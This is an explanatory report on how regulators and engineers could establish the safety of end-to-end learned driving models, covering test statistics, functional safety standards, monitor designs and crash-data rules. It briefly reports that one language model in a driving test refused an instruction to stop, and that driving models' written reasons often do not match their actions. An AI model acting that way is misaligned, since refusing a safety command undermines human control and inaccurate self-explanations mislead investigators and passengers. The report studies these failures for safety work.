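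Suppose a manufacturer picks 50 scenes at random from those it can stage, runs each both on a track and in simulation, and gets the same verdict every time. Statistically, the track and simulation verdicts could still differ in up to about 6% of such scenes. Simulating another million scenes would not lower that figure, because the extra runs add no information about the real world. The manufacturer needs more paired tests, and it should pay particular attention to scenes where the simulated car passes and the real one fails.

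The 50 pairs also apply only to scenes that someone can stage. According to the University of York's guidance, simulation is suitable for showing that a system can handle known triggers of unsafe behaviour, but less suitable for arguing that it can handle unknown ones. Some tests with real vehicles will therefore always be necessary.

Developers increasingly use learned simulators, often called world models. These neural networks take the present scene and the car's next action and generate what the sensors would record next. They can turn one recorded street into many variants, and their images look more like real footage than conventional computer graphics do. This makes closed-loop testing of end-to-end models much more practical.

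However, the test equipment is now also a learned system. If the world model's training data includes few examples of wheelchair users coming down from a kerb in snow, it may generate movements that no real person would make. A driving model trained on the same recordings may have the same gap. The simulated person could then move in the harmless way the driving model predicts, and the test would pass. An assessor should ask what data the two models share, and compare the simulator with recordings that neither was trained on, especially where the driving model departs from the path of the car that made the recording.

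Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a compromise in which the company, which develops self-driving lorries, drives a real lorry on an empty track while an onboard neural simulator inserts other road users into its sensor readings within a few milliseconds. The braking and steering are real, so the simulator no longer has to imitate them. The other road users, such as a motorcycle weaving in front of the lorry, are still synthetic, so anything the model learns from their appearance comes from simulated data.

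### Closed-loop results depend on the scenes

Public tests of end-to-end models show that scores depend heavily on who chose the scenes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) tested four such systems in critical situations and compared the results with their scores on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking based on simulated drives. The results differed significantly, which the paper attributes to different ways of generating test cases and assessing risk. Both evaluations were closed-loop, meaning they let the model's errors play out, but this was not enough to make their results agree.

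In the Safe2Drive tests, the scores of SimLingo and LEAD fell by more than half on harder scenes, which supports the same conclusion. Both are research models, so the results don't indicate how Tesla's or Wayve's systems would perform. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes research on the subject more generally as fragmented and lacking a unified approach to validation.

A driving score also leaves out how often each scene occurs on the road, which is needed to estimate risk. A model might fail 2% of scenes with a hidden pedestrian and run 0.01% of red lights. If a hidden pedestrian steps out at a critical distance once every 500,000 km, the model fails such a scene once every 25 million km. If the car meets a red light every 2 km, it runs one every 20,000 km. A test set with equal numbers of both scenes would make the pedestrian problem look 200 times worse than the red-light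 problem. The manufacturer also has to weight the results by severity, because not every failure ends in a crash, and hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than running a light at an empty junction.

Simulated comparisons between two versions of a model are somewhat more reliable. Nvidia, for example, measured Alpamayo-R1's improvements in simulation against a version that produced only trajectories. A flaw in the simulator may affect both versions about equally and leave their ranking unchanged. But an approval authority needs to know whether the better version is good enough, which a ranking doesn't show.

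### What 24 million kilometres can show

Field data avoid the problem of choosing scenes, because scenes in traffic occur in their natural proportions. But serious events are rare. If none occur in n kilometres, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3/n. This assumes that events happen independently at a constant rate λ per kilometre, so the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3.

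RDW reported about 24 million km with Tesla's system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That puts an upper bound of one per 8 million km on the rate of such incidents, though the actual rate could be far lower. A single relevant incident would loosen the bound to about one per 5 million km, so the bound depends considerably on how RDW classifies even one borderline crash.

The bound also describes the car and its driver together. If drivers prevent nine out of ten crashes that the model would otherwise cause, a bound of one per 8 million km for the pair is only one per 800,000 km for the model alone. Nobody has published the real proportion for Tesla's system. It is hard to measure because a driver who takes over rarely finds out what the car would have done. Developers can replay the takeover in simulation, but the result then depends on the simulator.

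Software updates weaken the record further. If the 24 million km were spread evenly over four versions, the newest would have driven only 6 million km, which gives a bound of one per 2 million km. When a change is small, kilometres driven by earlier versions are still some evidence about the new one, but this calculation doesn't show how much weight to give them.

Two more assumptions are easy to overlook. The first is that the mix of roads stays the same, since a clean record built mostly on motorways would be weak evidence of safety in city centres. The second is that events are independent, which is doubtful when nearly 40,000 cars use the same model, because a new design of temporary road marking could cause the same mistake in hundreds of them within a week. RDW has for now increased Tesla's mandatory reporting from yearly to monthly, so it should at least notice such a pattern sooner.

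### How far to prove a claim about deaths?

In the United States, about 1.2 people died for every 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, or one per 134 million km, according to federal figures. By the same rule, a fleet would need to drive about 400 million km without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than this average. At the pace of their first ten weeks or so, the Dutch Teslas would take about three years to drive that far. Dutch roads are safer than American ones, so a comparison with Dutch drivers would take longer.

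Showing an improvement is much harder. If the system causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, it would cause about 115 deaths over 19 billion km, compared with about 144 for human drivers. Chance alone can easily move either total by ten or more, so a fleet needs to drive roughly 19 billion km to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. The Dutch fleet would need well over a century to drive that far. A system that halved the death rate would need around 2.5 billion km, which is still more than any test programme could cover before approval.

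The choice of reference rate can also change the answer. DGITM's *Accident data for safety validation* (2022) uses the French national accident database to set reference safety levels, with separate figures for categories such as urban buses. Separate figures are better than one national average because a slow shuttle in a town centre and a car on a motorway face different risks. But narrower categories contain fewer crashes, which makes their reference rates less certain.

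Audits and tests can reduce the distance needed if an authority treats them as prior evidence. Suppose a model is either good, with one serious crash per 20 million km, or bad, with one per 2 million km. An assessor who considers the two equally likely should be about 90% confident that the model is good after 5 million km without a serious crash. If the audit and track tests had already made the assessor 80% confident, the same distance would raise this to 97%. However, the starting figure is a judgment, and a manufacturer that chooses it can make almost any distance look sufficient.

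### Indicators that come before a crash

Waiting for crashes is slow, and people may die in the meantime, so regulators also want measurements that reveal problems sooner. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs*, which considers how a future British regulator could monitor such vehicles, argues that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough. It recommends combining lagging indicators, which record harm, with leading indicators, which give earlier signs of risk.

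The SHRP2 data in the European Commission's October paper on safety performance indicators contain almost four near-crashes for every crash. An authority that counted near-crashes as a leading indicator, along with crashes, would therefore collect the same number of events in roughly a fifth of the distance needed when counting crashes alone. This helps only if the near-crashes have the same causes as the crashes.

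The better of the Commission's two indicators, distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.88, which means it rates a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Even with that score, most alarms would be false because crashes are so rare. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of crashes and also flags 20% of normal stretches, which is about what such a score allows. If one stretch in 10,000 ends in a crash, the indicator will raise about 2,500 false alarms for each crash it catches.

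A single alarm is therefore almost useless, but a change in the alarm rate across a fleet may be useful. If a new software version doubles the number of short following distances, the authority has a reason to investigate before anyone is hurt.

The data come from human drivers, however, and a learned model may fail in other ways. Humans often follow too closely before they crash, whereas an end-to-end model could keep a safe distance for months and then hit a pedestrian without responding. Developers can also train a model to score well on a published indicator, which may weaken the link between the indicator and crashes. An authority should recheck that link for each system as data on that system's crashes and near-crashes accumulate.

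The Commission has proposed adding leading indicators to the UN texts, along with more objective criteria for classifying reportable events. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a separate proposal to list existing metrics in the official guidance, including SAE's J3237, which covers assessing how a system performs the driving task. These references would help manufacturers measure the same things in the same way, but would not determine which values are acceptable.

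### What driverless fleets have shown

The cleanest field evidence comes from cars with nobody at the wheel, since no supervising driver prevents their crashes. Crash counts are not enough without mileage. The figures NHTSA published in 2022 also grouped crashes by the system fitted to the car, even if that system was switched off.

Waymo has the most useful record, because it publishes its mileage. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the company compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles (about 91 million km) with human benchmarks for similar vehicles, roads and locations. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Crashes with serious injuries were also significantly less frequent, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

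These differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Outsiders can check the crash counts, which came from federal reports, but the mileage came from Waymo. The main reservation is that the benchmark reflects average human drivers, whereas R185 refers to a competent and careful one. A 96% reduction is large enough to allow for that difference, but a system that is 20% better than the average driver might well be no better than a careful one.

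The result is also specific to Waymo's design, which has lidar, readable intermediate objects and a separate validation layer, and to the cities where Waymo operated. It is good evidence that a driving system with large learned components can be safer than the average human, but much weaker evidence that a camera-based end-to-end model in a private car can be. The manufacturer of such a car would need its own record of driverless operation.

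Even Waymo has not driven far enough to show that its fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. The fleet has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. At the average American death rate, about 2.4 deaths would be expected over that distance. A fleet with that death rate would have about a 9% chance of recording none, so even a record with no deaths would fall short of the usual 95% standard. The national average is also a poor guide for Waymo, because most of its miles were in cities.

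## Can the existing functional safety standards cover a learned driver?

Test drives can't prove before approval that a car is safe enough, so an authority also needs evidence from the design process. The car industry's main standards for this come from ISO, the international standards body. They cover the computer, brakes and power supply around an end-to-end model about as well as in any other car, but only partly cover the model itself. Engineers often respond by adding a simpler checker that can overrule the model.

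Suppose a driverless taxi with an end-to-end model approaches a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h. Someone is already walking across, but the taxi does not slow down. The standard that applies depends on the cause:

| Why the taxi fails to yield | Main standard |
|---|---|
| A memory fault changes one of the model's stored numbers | ISO 26262 |
| A programming mistake delays the camera images | ISO 26262 |
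| Everything works, but the model doesn't respond to the pedestrian in low sun | ISO 21448 |
| The model learned from drivers who did not yield | ISO/PAS 8800, together with ISO 21448 |

### Faults and integrity levels

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. Its drafters had single systems such as brakes or steering in mind, according to HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024).

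Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they rate each dangerous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could prevent harm. The taxi gets the worst rating on all three because the impact could kill, the taxi meets people on crossings during most trips, and nobody on board can brake.

These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The worst rating in all three categories gives ASIL D, the strictest level, and lowering any one rating by a step lowers the level by one. The same event in a supervised car might be ASIL C if an attentive driver could usually brake in time. Below ASIL A, ordinary quality management is enough.

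For hardware, the level includes a numerical limit. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW developed its approved Level 3 system, gives the ASIL D limit as one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours. If memory faults that could corrupt the model's output occur once per million hours, the computer's own checks must catch 99% of them and bring the car to a safe stop. This calculation doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it works equally well for a learned driver and a hand-written one. The same is true of the brakes and power supply.

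### Why the software rules do not transfer

Engineers have no generally accepted way to measure the failure rate of software, so ISO 26262 prescribes development methods instead, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the standard requires evidence for each software component, including safety requirements, unit verification and integration tests.

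In a modular planner, engineers can trace the requirement "stop for a person on a crossing" to the function that implements it, but an end-to-end model has no such function.

Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run, also loses most of its value for a neural network. In a hand-written planner, an untested branch may contain a dangerous mistake. But a neural network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one photograph of an empty car park can achieve almost full coverage without testing whether the network recognises pedestrians.

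Werling and colleagues see a deeper obstacle in the principle that engineers must resolve every error they find. In their example, a car must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre along the road. Enough testing will always reveal a case where the car fails. Engineers can make such cases rarer, but they can't eliminate them as they would a programming mistake.

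### Can one network contain its own backup?

Redundancy can make an ASIL D requirement easier to meet. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide the requirement between two ASIL B parts, a step called decomposition, if the parts are sufficiently independent and each meets the original requirement alone. Learned pedestrian detectors fail the second condition because each occasionally misses someone. Werling and colleagues conclude that each of their redundant sensor channels must keep the full integrity level.

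Independence is also a problem inside an end-to-end model. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose giving each sensor its own encoder, a part of the network that converts raw data into an internal representation. The model then combines these representations, so if the camera fails, the lidar encoder still supplies information about pedestrians.

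The idea is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The proposed implementation projects lidar points onto the camera image and feeds both through one shared vision transformer, so a mistake in the transformer could affect both sources. The paper leaves verifying their independence to future work. Engineers could switch off the camera and see whether the taxi still yields, but this would not show what happens when the camera works and the model misreads the image. Until someone can verify independence inside a network, an assessor should treat the whole model as one part.

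### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022 and often called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers dangerous behaviour that occurs when nothing has broken. If the taxi fails to respond to the pedestrian in low sun, the model's weakness in glare is a functional insufficiency, and the sun is the triggering condition that exposes it. The company can retrain the model, add a sensor that copes with glare, or keep the taxi off certain streets at sunset.

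The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | The taxi yields in daylight, and tests confirm it | The taxi would yield to someone on stilts, but nobody has tried |
| **Hazardous** | The taxi fails in low sun, and engineers know it | The taxi fails when a pedestrian carries a mirror, and nobody knows |

Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They stop when the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, which they must justify. BMW used a positive risk balance as its criterion, which requires the system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers would in the same conditions.

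Werling and colleagues turn such a criterion into a target by multiplying four factors: how often a situation occurs, how often the system then behaves dangerously, how often a collision follows, and how often the collision causes a given injury. Suppose the taxi company accepts one serious injury at crossings per 100 million hours. Its taxi meets someone on a crossing twice an hour. One failure to yield in ten leads to a collision, and half of the collisions cause serious injury. The taxi may then fail to yield at most once in 10 million encounters.

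Proving this with 95% confidence by driving would take about 30 million encounters without a failure. A fleet of 100 taxis running day and night would need 17 years. ISO 21448 suggests dividing the target among components, but Werling and colleagues say the standard is vague about how to do this.

Their own solution relies on separate sensor channels. In their example, three detectors using different sensors each encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two. The car brakes if at least two detectors report a pedestrian. If the detectors' errors are independent, the combination misses about one pedestrian in 91,000. Testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100 times as many encounters to support the same estimate. The taxi company can't use this method, because its model contains no separate detectors whose error rates it could combine.

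### Can the unknown hazardous area become small?

The existing standards can probably cover a narrow system. BMW's system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, so it should rarely encounter pedestrians crossing the road. A generalist model that drives throughout a city faces far more combinations of people, streets and weather.

The company can estimate how often its fleet will meet a hazard it has never seen. Suppose the fleet records 10 million encounters at crossings, and engineers find 40 types of condition in which the model fails, 15 of which appeared only once. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance of meeting an unseen type by dividing the number of types seen once by the total number of encounters. The chance that the next encounter involves a new hazardous condition is therefore about 15 in 10 million, which alone is 15 times the failure rate the company can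 accept.

Fixing the 40 known conditions does not directly lower this estimate, because the estimate concerns conditions nobody has seen. Retraining may still help if the model learns something general from the fixes, such as giving way to anyone whose face it cannot see. The company would need new data to show this. The estimate also relies on engineers noticing every failure to yield, including those where the pedestrian stepped back.

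Pretraining could shrink the unknown area, because a model that has seen millions of ordinary pictures may recognise a person in an unusual costume. But it could also add hazards. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that such models may detect objects that do not exist, which could cause needless braking, or fail to detect pedestrians. *Lessons learned and policy recommendations* (Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues, 2025), a report from an EU-funded project on AI in vehicles, says that ISO 21448 offers no specific method for ensuring that a model generalises safely. A company can therefore use the standard to organise its search for hazards, but must find its own evidence that the search has gone far enough.

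### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification for safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI without replacing either. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers first decide which parts remain under ISO 26262 and which need the AI specification. That paper's example is a model that estimates a battery's charge, a small part of a car, whereas the AI in the taxi does nearly all the driving.

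According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification describes a lifecycle in which engineers first derive safety requirements for the AI from what it must do, the inputs it will receive, safety analyses and weaknesses found in service. They then choose a type of model and protective measures, prepare the data, train the model, and verify and validate it. The results support an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Problems found on the road lead to new requirements, which restart the cycle.

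The datasets have their own lifecycle of requirements, design, collection, checks and maintenance. For the crossing, one requirement might be that the data include children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothing. For an end-to-end model, the requirements must also cover how the human drivers in the recordings behave. Suppose the company has 100,000 clips of people on crossings, and the driver failed to yield in 5% of them. The model would learn the wrong behaviour from those 5,000 clips. To remove them, the company first has to find them, perhaps with separate software that detects pedestrians and compares their paths with the car's.

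The safety-related properties in ISO/PAS 8800 help engineers turn "the model drives well" into statements they can test. Robustness, for instance, means that small changes in the input do not cause dangerous changes in the output. The company could add light rain to 1,000 crossing scenes and count how often the taxi no longer yields. Generalisation concerns scenes outside the training data, so the company needs crossings the model has never seen.

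Two of the specification's limits are especially important for end-to-end models. Werling and colleagues point out that it doesn't distinguish its methods by integrity level, so developers get little guidance on how much more work an ASIL D model needs than an ASIL A one. It also assumes that engineers have already divided the vehicle's safety target into performance targets for each AI component. When one model does the driving, that model must meet the whole target of one failure in 10 million encounters.

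### Does it suit large pretrained models?

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the principles of established kinds of machine learning but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A carmaker that collects its own data and trains its own network can follow most of the specification's lifecycle, but one that starts from another company's model cannot follow the early steps.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover examine this problem for language models in cars. They distinguish the upstream work of the laboratory that builds a general-purpose model from the downstream work of the carmaker that installs it. They drew up a safety argument using ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448, but parts of it remained incomplete, including how a safety monitor would work.

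They also tested four general-purpose models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns spoken instructions into vehicle commands. They used 30 instructions, ten each for motorways, junctions and car parks. Some models answered in under 0.1 seconds, while others took many seconds, and one model refused an instruction to stop.

The delays are weak evidence about faster models built for driving, such as Nvidia's. The refusal is more relevant, because general training can leave behaviour in a model that a carmaker neither wants nor expects. ISO/PAS 8800 covers value alignment, meaning that the AI's behaviour matches human values and the intended use, but Feakins and colleagues say it does so in only a few short sections. It suggests, among other things, specifying values for the model, which developers of language models often do with written instructions. For the crossing,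 the company could easily add an instruction to "always yield to pedestrians", but it would still have to test whether the model follows it.

The carmaker can still apply the lifecycle to the data and training it adds. For the original weights, it has to rely on tests of the finished car and safeguards outside the model, as the London company did in the earlier safety case.

### ISO/TS 5083 and the revisions under way

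The standards described so far deal with faults, insufficiencies and AI components. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) gives guidance on the complete driving system. It covers only Levels 3 and 4, so it does not apply to a supervised system such as Tesla's. It also exempts systems already in development or operation when it was published in April 2025.

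Under ISO/TS 5083, the company would define the taxi service, set a criterion for acceptable risk and derive safety requirements from that criterion. It would then design, verify and validate the system, and monitor it in service. A safety case ties this work together, as under UL 4600. The annex on AI in ISO/TS 5083 is informative, meaning that it contains no requirements. Wijbenga and colleagues say the document still lacks detailed guidance on updating models and on data drift, where road conditions gradually move away from those in the training data.

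ISO is revising most of this material:

- **ISO 26262:** Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) expects the third edition in the second quarter of 2028. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) said the new edition would adapt the software rules to machine learning.
- **ISO/PAS 8800:** ISO is developing a series of full international standards on AI safety. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, registered in October 2026, will contain general requirements, and later parts can cover particular AI methods. A separate report on applying the present specification to practical cases has been in preparation since June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.
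- **ISO/TS 5083:** ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, less than eight months after publication.

A carmaker seeking approval in 2027 will probably have to work from the existing editions. The planned parts on particular AI methods could help most, if one of them explains how to set and verify requirements for a model that does the whole driving task.

### A simpler checker around the model

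According to Ullrich and colleagues, either the AI in a driverless car must never make an error, or a monitoring component must catch its dangerous errors in time. Since nobody can show that a large model never errs, many designs use a monitor. In a common design called doer/checker/fallback, the learned model proposes a path, a simpler program checks it, and a fallback stops the car if the path fails the check.

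The checker could require that the taxi always be able to stop before a crossing that someone is using. At 50 km/h, with a 0.2-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the taxi needs about 15 metres to stop. The model can slow down smoothly from much further away. If it hasn't done so by about 15 metres from the crossing, the fallback brakes hard.

The checker can guarantee that the taxi stops before the crossing, whatever path the model proposes, provided that:

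1. the checker knows that someone is on the crossing, and where the crossing is;
2. the brakes and road surface allow 8 m/s²;
3. the checker and fallback work correctly and on time.

ISO 26262 suits the third condition well. The checker's rule might take a few hundred lines of ordinary code, which engineers can review, trace to requirements and test branch by branch. Retraining the model does not invalidate this work.

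The other conditions are harder to guarantee. On a wet road that allows braking at only 5 m/s², the taxi needs 22 metres to stop. If the checker still waits until the taxi is 15 metres from the crossing, the taxi will reach it at about 31 km/h. Engineers can always assume poor grip, but then the checker will interrupt more often on dry roads.

The rule also doesn't protect someone who runs onto the crossing when the taxi is 10 metres away. The checker could treat everybody near the kerb as a possible runner, but the taxi would then drive very slowly past every busy pavement. IEEE 2846, a standard described in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), formalises the assumptions that a driving system makes about reasonably foreseeable behaviour. A checker built on those assumptions protects people only if they behave as assumed. If the rule covers only collisions, a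 taxi can also cut just in front of a pedestrian without yielding and still comply.

### When the checker sees what the model sees

The most serious weakness is in the first condition. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a runtime monitor is valid only if the representations it observes are correct. If the checker takes its list of pedestrians from the driving model, it will approve a path through any pedestrian the model has missed.

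Suppose the model fails to yield at one occupied crossing in 10,000. In 80% of these failures it misses the pedestrian, and in the rest it detects the pedestrian but chooses a bad path. A perfect checker that uses the model's own perception catches only the bad paths, so the taxi still fails at one occupied crossing in 12,500.

Now suppose the checker has its own lidar and misses one pedestrian in 1,000, independently of the model. The taxi then fails at one crossing in 10 million, which meets the company's target. But if just 1% of the model's failures occur in conditions where the lidar also misses the pedestrian, such as heavy spray, the rate rises to about one in 900,000, or 11 times the target. Using different sensors reduces such overlaps but doesn't always remove them. Werling and colleagues report that lidar and radar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background.

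BMW's design is an example of a strong checker. Camera, lidar and radar each feed a separate channel that checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two channels detect a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path, so a false detection in one channel can't cause an emergency stop by itself. Werling and colleagues' example uses neural networks for all three channels, trained on independent datasets to make shared errors less likely.

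This approach brings back the separate perception and hand-written rules that end-to-end designers hoped to remove. The taxi company would still benefit from the model's smoother driving and better handling of unusual situations, but only where those rules allow it. If the checker's perception is also learned, ISO 26262 cannot fully cover it either.

Other monitors check the model without analyzing the scene themselves. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data or warning signs inside the network. They may catch unfamiliar weather or an uncertain model, but a model can miss a pedestrian in an ordinary scene. They are therefore useful alongside a checker that has its own perception, but are a poor replacement for one.

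### Sufficient, incomplete or mistaken?

The most favourable of three common views of the functional safety standards is that their principles already work and engineers need to apply them to new designs. Kirchner and colleagues take roughly this position when they describe how redundancy could work inside a transformer. Their paper proposes a concept but reports no experiments, so it shows what a compliant network might look like without showing that it would be safe.

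Others want to extend the standards. Werling and colleagues say that existing standards alone are not enough to validate systems at Level 3 and above. They propose linking ASILs to failure probabilities, as the general industrial standard IEC 61508 does, and agreeing on how to divide requirements among parts that are sometimes wrong. They have the best evidence of the three camps, because BMW used their framework to get a system approved. But that system has separate channels and a very narrow task, so its approval is weak evidence that the same extensions would be enough for an end-to-end model driving in a city.

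The most critical view is that the standards rest on the wrong assumptions. Wijbenga and colleagues argue that existing rules are written for static, fully validated software, whereas AI systems keep learning. This is partly mistaken for current cars, since a released model normally stays fixed until the next update. Feakins and colleagues make a criticism that is harder to answer, which is that the standards are written for manufacturers that control development from the first data to the finished product, and a manufacturer using a general-purpose model lacks that control.

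Extending the standards seems the most sensible course. Their treatment of hardware, brakes and simple checkers is sound, and there is nothing to gain by replacing it. They lack an agreed way to show that a single large model meets a very demanding safety target, and more detailed procedures won't provide one unless researchers also find better evidence. Until then, a checker with independent perception is the most convincing way to use the existing standards for a driverless car.

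### Which laws require a standard?

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Most vehicle laws stop short of that:

| Law or scheme | Role of the standards |
|---|---|
| UN R157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but the manufacturer may use other methods |
| UN R185 | The manufacturer can cite conformity as evidence in its safety case |
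| US federal vehicle standards | They do not require conformity with these ISO standards |
| Britain's pilot scheme | Officials list standards for the assessment, but an applicant can justify an equivalent alternative |
| China's GB 47955 and GB 44721 | These national standards are themselves mandatory from 2027; ISO standards do not replace them |

The UN's working group on AI in vehicles also treats the standards as guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 among the group's references and describes the risk management practices in the group's May draft as illustrative.

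The standards have more force in practice than this suggests. Carmakers often write ISO 26262 into contracts with suppliers, and a company that ignores it may have to explain to an authority, or later to a court, why its own method was as good. The taxi company could reasonably depart from the rules on structural coverage, because coverage reveals so little about a neural network. It would find it much harder to justify a driving computer that did not meet the hardware limits.

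## Must the model be able to explain its decisions?

The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles has no performance requirement that a driving model explain why it braked or steered. The manufacturer must instead document the design, record crash data and give users the information they need. Some vision-language-action models write a reason for each manoeuvre, but experiments in 2026 found that the reasons often had little influence on the driving, and some did not match it.

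### Four meanings of explainability

After a crash, four people might each want a different explanation. An auditor wants to know how the company designed and trained the system. An investigator wants to know what happened in the last few seconds. A passenger wants to know whether the car still works and what to do next. A safety engineer wants to know why the model braked late, because the cause determines whether it will do so again. A manufacturer can answer the first three questions without being able to answer the fourth.

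| Demand | UN R185 and GTR 26 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents for the auditor | Safety case and safety management records | Software architecture, safety concept and test results | None before sale; NHTSA can demand them in an investigation |
| Crash reconstruction | A data storage system in the car | A list of events the system must record | Crash reports; a recorder is optional |
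| Information for the user | Rules on interaction between user and system | Safety information and an operating manual | No standard on explaining automated driving to users |
| Why the model acted | Not among the main provisions | No general duty | No general duty; NHTSA can ask in an investigation |

The UN entries follow the outline of GTR 26 in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The outline lists six groups of provisions, and explaining individual decisions is not one of them. The EU's AI Act has its own transparency duties, which a later section covers.

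The original version of the EU application form on EUR-Lex requires an outline of the software architecture and the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". The maker of a modular system can submit the planner's rules. For an end-to-end model, an accurate block diagram may show little more than a single block between the cameras and the brakes, so the company's training records are more useful. Wijbenga and colleagues also point to model cards, in which developers describe a model for different kinds of user.

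The EU regulation requires that passengers get adequate information wherever safe operation depends on it. The car must report major failures and signal when it is about to bring itself to a stop. It does not have to explain ordinary manoeuvres, and passengers rarely need it to. In a supervised car, a fluent explanation on the screen could do harm by making the driver trust the system too much.

Under EU rules, if a risk to someone's life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. This is hard to check without insight into the model. An inspector can read the formula that a modular planner uses to compare paths and confirm that it doesn't include age or disability. With an end-to-end model, the inspector can only run pairs of scenes that differ in who the pedestrian is. If the car brakes 0.2 seconds later for wheelchair users, the test can't show whether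 the model is slow to recognise wheelchairs or has learned to give their users less space.

### What the recorders must store

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of basic vehicle data around a crash, such as speed, braking and seat belt use. US rules do not require carmakers to fit recorders, but they set requirements for any that are fitted. The data show how the car moved but little about how software was driving it.

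Connected Automated Driving reports that the draft GTR requires vehicles to have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the system must record time-stamped events such as switching a feature on or off, leaving the operational design domain and starting a fallback response. It must also record continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a trigger such as a collision.

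An April 2026 proposal, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have made R185 require images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. In May, GlobalAutoRegs described the same change to the GTR. WP.29 amended R185's recording specifications before adopting the regulation in June, so images are probably now compulsory. They are especially useful for an end-to-end model, whose main input is camera images.

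The EU's 2022 regulation lists 17 kinds of event, including the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a system failure. For each, the car must record the date, time, position, software version and "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". This is the closest the regulation's recording rules come to requiring an explanation. The clause gives no examples, so a manufacturer could probably comply with an entry such as "obstacle in path", which doesn't describe how the model reached its decision. The required data do not include images or detected objects.

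SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out that without a human driver, the driving system's data could be the only first-hand account of a collision. Investigators therefore need to be able to trust and read its records. The EU requires protection against manipulation, and draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs requires access through a publicly available standard. As of February 2026, the UN working group had not agreed on fire-resistant storage, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). The group also deferred its decision on event data recorders for automated vehicles until it had analysed their overlap with data storage systems for automated driving.

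The same data have to serve two purposes, which Chen and Hynd (2025) describe in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* as monitoring safety performance and investigating incidents. A few numbers per event are enough for an authority to monitor how often a fleet brakes hard, but it may need everything the model received to explain one crash.

### What the data would reveal about one crash

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, 25 metres ahead of a driverless taxi controlled by an end-to-end model. The taxi is travelling at 50 km/h and hits the pedestrian because its brakes take hold after 1.1 seconds instead of 0.8. The taxi has an event data recorder and a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) that stores images.

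| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the system driving? | Activation record and software version | Yes, and investigators know which version |
| Did a component fail? | Failure records | No failure detected |
| When did the pedestrian appear? | Images | About two seconds before impact |
| When and how hard did the taxi brake? | Speed and braking data | About one second before impact, at 8 m/s² |
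| Why did it brake 0.3 seconds too late? | None | Unknown |
| Why was it doing 50 km/h beside parked vans? | None | Unknown |

Event records alone would not be enough to reconstruct this timeline. The EU requires their timestamps to be accurate only to within a second, and the taxi braked for about that long. The records must also preserve the order of events, so investigators would know that the emergency manoeuvre began before the collision, but not whether it began 0.3 or 0.9 seconds before.

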